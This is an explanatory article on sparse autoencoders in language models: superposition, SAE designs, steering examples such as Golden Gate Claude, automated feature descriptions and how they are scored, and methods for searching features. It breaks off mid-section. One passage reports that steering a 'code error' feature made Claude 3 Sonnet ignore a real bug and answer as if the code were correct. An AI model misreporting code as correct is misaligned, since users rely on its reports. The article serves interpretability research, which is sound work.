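# Finding and editing sparse autoencoder features from natural-language descriptions

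## Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate units called features. Some features respond to a particular landmark, others to sarcasm or to bugs in code. Each feature has a fixed direction inside the model, and a user can change the text the model writes by pushing its activity along that direction, without retraining the model or adding words to the prompt. Interventions like this are called steering.

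An SAE can contain millions of unnamed features. If each one has a short text description, a user can search them in plain language. For example, someone who wants more formal prose can type that request, find features with matching descriptions and increase their activations. This method is appealing because the user can see what they are changing. But it relies on several assumptions about how models store concepts and whether the descriptions are accurate, and some of these are better supported than others.

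### Layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

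Much of the vocabulary for describing this comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes layers as passing information through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

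This additive structure makes editing possible. Anything that enters the stream at one layer stays there for later layers to use unless one of them removes it, so a change in the middle of the model can influence all the computation that follows. The structure also makes the stream hard to interpret, because rotating the whole space and the surrounding weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. We therefore have no reason to expect any individual coordinate to represent anything.

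### Why single neurons mix concepts

The neurons inside the MLPs looked like better candidates, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which singles out particular axes. Some neurons in image models match a recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle, but such clean cases seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

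The usual explanation combines two ideas. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and represents several concepts at once by adding their directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

The second idea is superposition, which means that a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can fit only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. These extra directions are useful to a model because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*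 (2026) points out that when there are more concepts than neurons, the concepts cannot each have their own neuron, by the pigeonhole principle.

Superposition makes features interfere with each other. If two directions are not quite at right angles, activating one looks like slightly activating the other. This interference is tolerable when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are relevant to any given token, because interfering concepts are then rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five,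 arranged as a pentagon.

The experiment shows that superposition can occur in a neural network. It is less clear how far the result applies to large models, as the researchers who ran it stressed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that the linear hypothesis is also contested.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock, then it should be possible to recover the stock by looking at enough activations. An SAE is a fairly cheap way to attempt this. Researchers run a language model over a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features. The SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

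z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and z is a much longer vector with one entry per feature. The simple function σ keeps almost all entries of z at zero, and the nonzero entries give the activation values of the features active on that token. The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec.

Each feature therefore has two vectors, which can differ. Its row of W_enc is a detector that measures whether the feature is present. Its column of W_dec is the decoder direction, which the feature adds to x̂ when it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder direction as the natural representation of the concept, because a detector may also reflect other signals. Steering also normally uses the decoder direction.

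Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, S(z), penalises the use of many or large feature values, and λ sets the balance between them. The loss does not measure meaning, but researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from few parts is to find the parts that the model itself uses.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the largest early test of that hope in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, which suggests that most of these features did not simply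 duplicate individual neurons.

However, the reconstruction was far from perfect. It explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-feature SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. Its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The features therefore miss much of what the model uses, and sensible editing methods leave the part of the activations they miss unchanged.

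### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

SAEs differ mainly in the function σ and its accompanying penalty. The three common versions all begin with the raw encoder scores, W_enc x + b_enc.

The original version uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its sparsity comes from an L1 penalty, the sum of all the activation values. L1 penalizes the size of a value as well as its presence, so training shrinks every active feature towards zero. A feature's score may also be slightly positive when the concept is absent. ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the offset to block them makes the genuine values too small.

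TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. The developer chooses k, the number of features that may be active, but k is then the same for every token, however complex its context.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, paired it with an L0 penalty, which counts the active features regardless of how large their scores are. This count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for ordinary training methods to follow, and they estimated one from scores close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as faithfully as TopK at the same sparsity, and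 raters found the two methods' features about equally interpretable.

Both newer versions are in wide use. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and 1 million features, with a target of between 10 and 150 active at a time. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 50 or 100 active features. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses SAEs from both families. Its TopK SAEs have exactly 50 features active on each token, while in its JumpReLU SAE the number fluctuates around 50. However, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope 2 wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritized fundamental research on such tools.

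### Steering

In its simplest form, steering is one addition:

h' = h + αd

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer (the x of the equations above), d is a feature's decoder direction, and α is the strength of the edit. The later layers then process h' in place of h. A positive α pushes the output towards whatever the feature represents, and a negative α pushes it away. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the original behaviour exactly.

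The public website Neuronpedia uses this formula as its default. Its guide, *Steering*, explains that users search for features by description, set the strength of each with a slider, and see replies from the default and steered models side by side. A strength is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. One example in the guide gives a feature a strength of 38.5 and then applies a separate multiplier of 4, for an effective strength of 154. Other authors report strength as a multiple of the feature's largest observed activation, which is not comparable with Neuronpedia's numbers.

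### Golden Gate Claude

A demonstration in May 2024 made feature steering widely known. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their largest SAE, number 31,164,353, whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the SAE only on text. It also activated, more weakly, on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

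They then clamped the feature, holding its activation at ten times the highest value observed on the SAE's training data instead of adding a fixed amount. They applied the clamp at every token position and left unchanged the part of each model activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. In the published example, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic put a version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic said the demo involved neither prompting the model to play a bridge nor fine-tuning, and called it "a precise, surgical change". That phrase describes the location of the edit better than its effect, since the model mentioned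 the bridge in reply to most questions, even when it was irrelevant.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting results, and experimented with values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspected that they needed large values because they were changing only one feature, when several related features would normally be active together.

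The effects went beyond changes of topic. Clamping a "code error" feature to three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that correct code would have produced. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that some features control behaviour in line with their apparent meaning, but not how many do.

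### From a request to a checked edit

Later in 2024 the company Goodfire offered users a catalogue of features to edit. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how Goodfire trained an SAE on one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used Claude to label the features, and built a chat window with suggested features to adjust. Some features were easy to steer with, but others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire had retired the demo and its programming interface by February 2026, but the sequence of steps is still a good template.

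Before a user can request a "formal writing style", someone has to train an SAE on the model and give each feature a description. A search then compares the request with those descriptions and returns candidates, perhaps features for legal prose, academic vocabulary and polite letters. The user, or a program acting for them, chooses among these and should prefer features that make the model *write* formally over features that only respond when it reads formal text. Each chosen feature gets a value, and the resulting list is an edit set, which the user can save with the base model as a model variant. The variant is then run on ordinary prompts to check whether the chosen features changed as intended and others stayed the same, whether the replies are more formal, and whether they still make sense and answer the question.

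## How features get their descriptions

A large SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the descriptions. When a description is wrong or vague, users have trouble finding the feature and can easily misuse it.

### Writing a description from examples

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, which was developed at OpenAI. The researchers applied it to single neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through the model, recorded each neuron's activation on every token, and showed GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. To score the description, the researchers gave GPT-4 the description and text without the recorded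 activations, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token.

Most of the descriptions scored badly. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Part of the problem was that a polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description.

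In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs and found that SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons. They ran 10 million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, put the active tokens in double angle brackets, and listed the activation values after each excerpt. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a concise description of the pattern. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

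Some features never get a description because the sample contains no text that activates them. In the Gemma SAEs with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of features per layer were never active on the 10 million tokens. That share fell to 1% on text closer to the SAEs' training data, so the choice of text partly determines which features a user can search for.

The procedure has changed little since. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate bin for those that don't activate it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives snippets from 10 documents across the bins and writes a description of at most 20 words. The same model then uses the description to predict the bins of 50 documents.

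### Too broad and too narrow

A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, illustrated this with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test text contains "stop" 30 times after "don't", 10 times after "won't" and 60 times elsewhere. The feature is active in 40 of these 100 places. Precision is the share of the places a description covers where the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's active places that the description covers. The description "stop" therefore has 40% precision and 100% recall. Narrowing it to "stop" after "don't" raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 75%, because it misses the 10 places after "won't".

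| Description | Places covered | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" (too broad) | 100 | 40 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" (too narrow) | 30 | 30 | 30/30 = 1.00 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The broad description is probably more harmful for editing. Someone who wants the model to write about stopping would find this feature and boost it, although the feature is mostly about carrying on. The narrow description is accurate but incomplete, so a search for "won't stop" might miss the feature.

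The choice of examples partly determines which error occurs. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples for one feature, the describing model wrote about the concept of a buffer. Examples from the feature's whole range of activation values also included "buff" and "Buffy", and produced a broader description that better predicted where the feature was active (0.93 accuracy against 0.74 on one test). But wider sampling can hide a pattern. For another feature, it produced a muddled description of prepositions, articles and words for quantity, with accuracy close to chance. The strongest examples produced a description of food and leftovers, with 0.89 accuracy. On average, sampling from the whole range gave better scores.

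### Scoring by prediction

Bills and colleagues' scoring method is called simulation. If aₜ is the feature's real activation value on token t and sₜ is the predicted value, the score is the correlation between them:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all the tokens tested. Simulation requires the scoring model to find the right tokens as well as the right kind of text, but it is poor at catching descriptions that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The OpenAI score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts reveals the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵,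 or about 0.5%. The description can therefore get a perfect score even though its precision is only 0.5.

Detection is a simpler test, in which the scoring model is given the description and a mixture of excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The median accuracy was 0.74, against 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. Detection doesn't check which token activates the feature, and randomly chosen inactive excerpts make it too easy. For example, few of them would contain "stop", so the description "the word *stop*" would pass even if the feature were active on only some uses of the word.

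A variant called fuzzing marks certain tokens in each excerpt, and the scoring model judges whether they fit the description. This tests whether the description fits the tokens, but not always whether it fits their context. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' sample was active on phrases such as "is needed" and had the description "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right verbs but was too vague about the sentences in which they activated the feature.

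Paulo and colleagues also tested an embedding method, which uses a small model to turn the description and the excerpts into vectors and then measures how similar the vectors are. The table gives their estimated costs for 100 excerpts per feature, using Llama 70B for every method except embedding. It also gives the correlation of each method's scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Method | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
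|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict a value for each token | $3,600–$18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Identify the excerpts where the feature is active | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether marked tokens fit | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Compare description and excerpt vectors | $50 | 0.32 |

Even detection costs about 30 times as much as writing the descriptions, which is a reason to score only a sample of them or use fewer excerpts.

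All four methods test what a feature responds to, but a user who wants to edit a model needs to know what the feature *does*. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed intervention scoring. They generate text with and without an edit to the feature, then measure how much more probable the description becomes to a scoring model that has read the edited text:

S = average log p(description | edited text) − average log p(description | ordinary text)

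Intervention scores were compared only between edits of equal strength, measured by how far each edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities, because a strong enough edit can force the same output every time, which makes it trivially easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One feature made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs, and a catalogue that dropped low-scoring descriptions might have discarded it. Intervention scoring has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't measure when a feature is normally active, and it requires new text for every feature and strength.

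### Descriptions from outputs and weights

EleutherAI found a clear case of such an output feature in Pythia, a small open model. The feature was active on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. The model's unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by this matrix gave a list of tokens headed by "her", "she" and "herself". With that list, the describing model could identify the feature as one that promotes female pronouns.

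Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues built two description methods on this idea in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). VocabProj takes the top tokens from the same multiplication and has a language model describe them. TokenChange edits the feature during a run and describes the tokens whose scores change most. They found that combining descriptions of inputs and outputs was more faithful than using either alone. VocabProj can also help with features that seem dead. It described one as being about gaming, players and game mechanics, and the researchers used that description to find text that activated the feature.

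Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid both example texts and a describing model. They calculate two lists of token scores for each feature from the weights alone:

input scores = W_E w

output scores = W_U N(d)

Here w is the feature's detector (its row of W_enc), d is its decoder direction, and N is the model's final normalisation step. W_E and W_U are the embedding and unembedding matrices, with one row per token. A high input score means a token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

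About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified by output score, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. The share in Llama 3.1 8B rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one fairly late layer, so the trend across layers is more informative than the totals.

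They then checked the predictions by ablation, setting each of 100 semantic features per layer to zero on text that strongly activated it. They did the same with a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active on the same token. The semantic feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is good evidence that the token lists reflect real effects. But the method favours features tied to a few related words, such as "freezer" and "frozen", and would probably miss a quality like formality, which is spread over many words. Other features mainly changed where the next layer's attention went, which a list of words does little to describe.

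What activates a feature and what it promotes can be quite different. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The paper's system, DAFI, is a language-model agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are linked. It tests the input description on prompts that should activate the feature and on similar prompts that should not, tests the output description by boosting the feature, and revises for up to ten rounds. In 70.7% of the features with reliable input and output descriptions, the two meanings were not equivalent. For most of these features, a search over ordinary input descriptions would give a misleading idea of what boosting the feature does.

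DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7% on how well they covered the promoted tokens, against 27.8% for TokenChange. The comparison favours DAFI because it revises its descriptions against the same measure. DAFI also used about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per feature, against about 5,000 for TokenChange, so it is practical for a shortlist of features but not for millions. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs less computation for large catalogues. They insert decoder directions into a language model and fine-tune its later layers to describe them in words. The trained model can describe features it did not see in training, including features from other SAEs, without example texts.

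### How reliable the descriptions are

Huang and colleagues tested the OpenAI descriptions directly, using 300 neurons sampled from those with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they generated sentences that fitted the description and collected other sentences in which the neuron was active. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For instance, a neuron described as responding to days of the week didn't activate on "Thursday" but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among the sampled neurons, descriptions with higher OpenAI scores were not more accurate.

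Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that mattered to the model's behaviour. In one kind of test, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is" and set some of its neurons to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description worked about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by directly measuring which tokens activated them worked much better, so the descriptions had missed useful neurons. These results only partly apply to SAE features, most of which have cleaner meanings than neurons.

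Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic descriptions of SAE features still tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. To test precision better, they replaced random inactive sentences with ones similar to the active sentences. In the earlier example, a sentence such as "the bus stop is closed" would count against the description "the word *stop*". They also improved the descriptions by splitting them into components and refining them over several rounds.

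Descriptions of abstract behaviour need particular care. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that appear to represent reasoning because they are more active on reasoning text than on other text. It found that SAEs can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning, such as stock phrases, over the reasoning itself. Boosting a feature that responds to these cues might produce more phrases like "let us think step by step" without improving the answers.

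Two studies from 2026 raise doubts about the scores themselves. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues rescored the same features while changing the text collection, the random choice of examples, the describing model or the wording of the description. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but individual features' scores varied. With simulation or detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even though it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test. A score from a single run is therefore a weak reason to prefer one feature over another.

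Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. For 500 GPT-2 features, correctly marked examples had an average of 1.9 marked tokens and incorrectly marked ones had 3.6. A rule based only on the number of marks, including how many the incorrect examples carried, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without using the descriptions. Language models given the descriptions reached 0.838. The models didn't appear to be using the count, so their scores need not be wrong, but a high score on these tests is not by itself evidence of a good description. Chen also ran a simulation test on ordinary stretches of text, which lack these cues. Predictions from the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activation values, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. The descriptions therefore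 contain real but limited information.

An SAE can get a high average interpretability score without having found meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with some parts fixed at random, including versions with random decoder directions. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An entirely untrained SAE scored only about 0.55 in Paulo and colleagues' tests, so the scores do reflect some structure. But steering relies on the decoder direction, and scores based on when a feature is active are weak evidence about that direction.

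### Feature splitting and absorption

Some problems come from how an SAE divides up concepts, and better-worded descriptions can't fully solve them. A small SAE might have one feature for formal prose where a larger one has separate features for contracts, journal articles and official letters. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that some SAEs trained for a single task split concepts too finely.

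Splitting can be useful, since a user may want only the style of contracts. But a model that describes each feature from its own examples alone may call all three "formal language". Paulo and colleagues note that many existing descriptions do not distinguish between features with similar directions. EleutherAI tried using text that activates a feature's nearest neighbours as counterexamples, but similar features are often active on the same text, and its method did not fully account for this overlap.

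Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that begin with "s" and a specific one for the word "short". Reconstructing the activation for "short" should require both features, but the training loss rewards using fewer. The SAE can use one fewer by adding the general feature's direction to the "short" feature's decoder direction. The general feature then stays inactive on "short" but still activates on most other words that begin with "s".

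The general feature's description, "words that begin with *s*", would look right in almost every example, and a test on randomly chosen text would rarely reveal that the feature misses "short". Ablating the feature would reveal this, because the information about the first letter would remain wherever the model reads "short". The "short" feature's description would be misleading too, since boosting that feature would also push the model towards whatever the general feature promotes.

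## Searching for features that match a request

Describing a feature means working out what a given feature stands for. A user has the opposite problem, because they know what they want, such as a more formal tone, and need to find features that produce it. In *ESSI*, a method for image generators, Baker (2026) calls the first task "feature to concept" and the second "concept to feature". Good descriptions help with the second task but aren't enough, because a catalogue can describe every feature correctly and still contain nothing for a given request, or twenty features that all seem to fit.

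A user can find candidate features in three main ways: by searching feature descriptions, by checking which features are active on a piece of text, or by comparing the features active on two sets of texts. Searching descriptions takes only a few words, while the other two methods need example texts.

### Searching the descriptions

Semantic search ranks descriptions by meaning, so a match need not share any words with the request. A separate embedding model turns the request into a vector, and does the same for every description in advance. The search then calculates the cosine similarity between the request's vector q and each description's vector t:

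cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts are barely related. The search returns a list of the features with the highest values.

Neuronpedia offers this kind of search over more than 50 million features and other vectors. According to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the search uses an OpenAI embedding model with 256 numbers per vector, and a search for "cat" also returns "feline", "tabby" and "animal". Goodfire's service, now retired, had a search function that took a request such as "formal writing style" and returned ten features by default.

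Take an invented catalogue of six features, with invented similarities to two requests:

| Description (invented) | Similarity to "formal writing style" (invented) | Similarity to "polite business emails" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| discussion of writing style and tone | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| formal language in official letters | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| formal dress and etiquette | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| courteous closings in correspondence | 0.47 | 0.72 |
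| wording of contracts and statutes | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| start of the assistant's reply | 0.14 | 0.17 |

If a search for "formal writing style" returns four features but the user wants polite emails, they can rerank the four against that second request. This moves the feature for courteous closings to the top and the one for formal dress to the bottom. Goodfire had a rerank function for this. Reranking can't recover a feature that the first search left out, so it makes sense to start with a long list.

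The best match in this example is a poor choice because a feature for *discussion* of style might make the model generate text about tone instead of changing the tone of its text.

A user who has found one good feature can look at its neighbours, which may include features that the wording of the request missed. Goodfire's neighbors function took a feature or a group of features and returned the ten nearest. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire found that features for related ideas often formed clusters. One cluster had separate features for closely related types of behaviour, but Goodfire had not checked whether those features had different effects.

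Semantic search results also change when the feature descriptions change. Neuronpedia has rewritten many of its descriptions for Gemma 2 features with newer models, so the same request may now return different features from the same SAE.

### Running text through the model

A user can supply a passage that contains what they want to find instead of describing it. The model processes the passage, the SAE calculates every feature's activation on every token, and the search tool combines each feature's activations into one score for ranking. The ranking doesn't depend on feature descriptions, but the user will probably need them to understand the results.

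The ranking depends heavily on how the tool combines a feature's activations across tokens. Goodfire's inspect function could rank features by the number of tokens on which they were active (the default), or by their mean, maximum or total activation. On a joke, a feature that is weakly active throughout would rank highly by number of tokens, while one that is strongly active only on the punchline would rank highly by maximum.

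Neuronpedia ranks features by their highest activation by default. If the user selects particular tokens, it ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. Its guide uses the example of a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user selects the two words of the title, the first result is a feature that activates on "Great". This matches the search but would be useless to someone looking for a feature about Victorian novels.

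Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, introduced a version of the search that lists the top features for each token, one SAE at a time. It can hide the marker at the start of the text, where activations can be high enough to obscure all the others, and features that are active on a large share of all text. This second filter removes many irrelevant features, but it can also remove the right one. To find a general feature for words beginning with "z", Lin had to loosen the filter, because such a feature should be active more often than one for "zebra". The search found a candidate, and Lin confirmed that it was active on all 427 words in a Scrabble list of z-words. That test rules out gaps caused by absorption, at least for those words, but it doesn't show that the feature stays inactive on words that don't begin with "z".

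Searching by activation works well when the user has an example of the behaviour they want to change. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. The researchers ranked features by their activation on the faulty reply and found a highly active feature for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and left the rest of the answer in English.

It usually isn't obvious which feature produces the quality a user cares about, because a passage also activates features for its grammar, topic and format, and the most active features aren't always the most influential. In one hand-picked example, Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Its feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but ranked 70th by activation.

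### Comparing two sets of texts

Contrastive search removes some of this clutter by subtraction. The user supplies one set of texts that have the desired property (A) and another set that lack it (B). The search calculates each feature's mean activation over each set and ranks features by the difference:

cᵢ = z̄ᵢ(A) − z̄ᵢ(B)

Here z̄ᵢ(A) is the mean activation of feature i over the texts in A. Features with large positive differences are candidates for boosting, and those with large negative differences for suppression. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that keeps only a chosen number of features from each end of the ranking. Another method in the paper also accounts for how much each feature's activation varies within the two sets.

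Goodfire's contrast function took two sets of conversations and returned five features for each by default. In the documentation's example, each set contains one conversation, and both begin with the user asking "Hi how are you?" One reply starts "I'm doing well" and the other "Arr my spirits be high". The code calls the two groups of features "formal" and "informal", but the second reply is pirate talk, so the "informal" group could easily consist of features for pirates, sailing or old-fashioned speech. A contrastive search finds whatever differs between the sets, including differences the user didn't intend. Using many varied pairs makes these accidental differences more likely to cancel out. The documentation also combines the two kinds of search by reranking the features from the comparison against the phrase "writing style".

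There are several ways to score the difference. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) sets negative differences to zero and divides the rest by the largest, which gives scores between 0 and 1. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ignores the size of the activations. It calculates the share of prompts in each set on which a feature is active at all, subtracts one share from the other, and keeps the top 300 features. These two approaches can produce opposite rankings, as in this invented comparison of formal and casual replies:

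| Feature (invented) | Mean activation, formal | Mean activation, casual | Difference | Share active, formal | Share active, casual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of the assistant's reply | 9.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| legal citations | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| formal vocabulary | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

The formal-vocabulary feature ranks last by mean activation. The start-of-reply feature ranks above it because its values are large everywhere, and the legal-citation feature ranks above it because a few replies are full of case law. Formal vocabulary ranks first by a wide margin if the features are ranked by share of replies instead. But this method gives the start-of-reply feature a score of zero, which would be a mistake if the strength of that feature helps set the tone.

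A second comparison set can help isolate the right property. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied the philosophical vocabulary that small models tend to use when a user asks them open questions such as "what fascinates you?" For Qwen3-1.7B, they compared 1,633 replies that used this vocabulary with 367 replies that answered the same kind of question without it, and with 1,994 replies about practical matters such as recipes and car repair. They put the two differences on a common scale and averaged them. A feature that merely responds to personal questions would do well in the comparison with practical replies but not in the one with other answers to personal questions.

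Baker achieves something similar with images. To find features for horses, the method counts only the part of each picture that contains the horse, so that fields and fences don't affect the ranking. It then ranks features by the difference in their share of all activation:

scoreᵢ = z̄ᵢ(A) / Σⱼ z̄ⱼ(A) − z̄ᵢ(B) / Σⱼ z̄ⱼ(B)

Baker keeps the fewest features from the top of the list, up to 64, that let a simple classifier recognise the concept with at least 95% of the accuracy it achieves with every feature. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it selects features that are good at *detecting* the concept. Baker treats accuracy only as a stand-in for what matters, whether the features can add or remove the concept.

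### Finding language features in two ways

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language* (2025), Zwirner, Hu and colleagues used both activations and descriptions to look for features specific to German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They worked with existing SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

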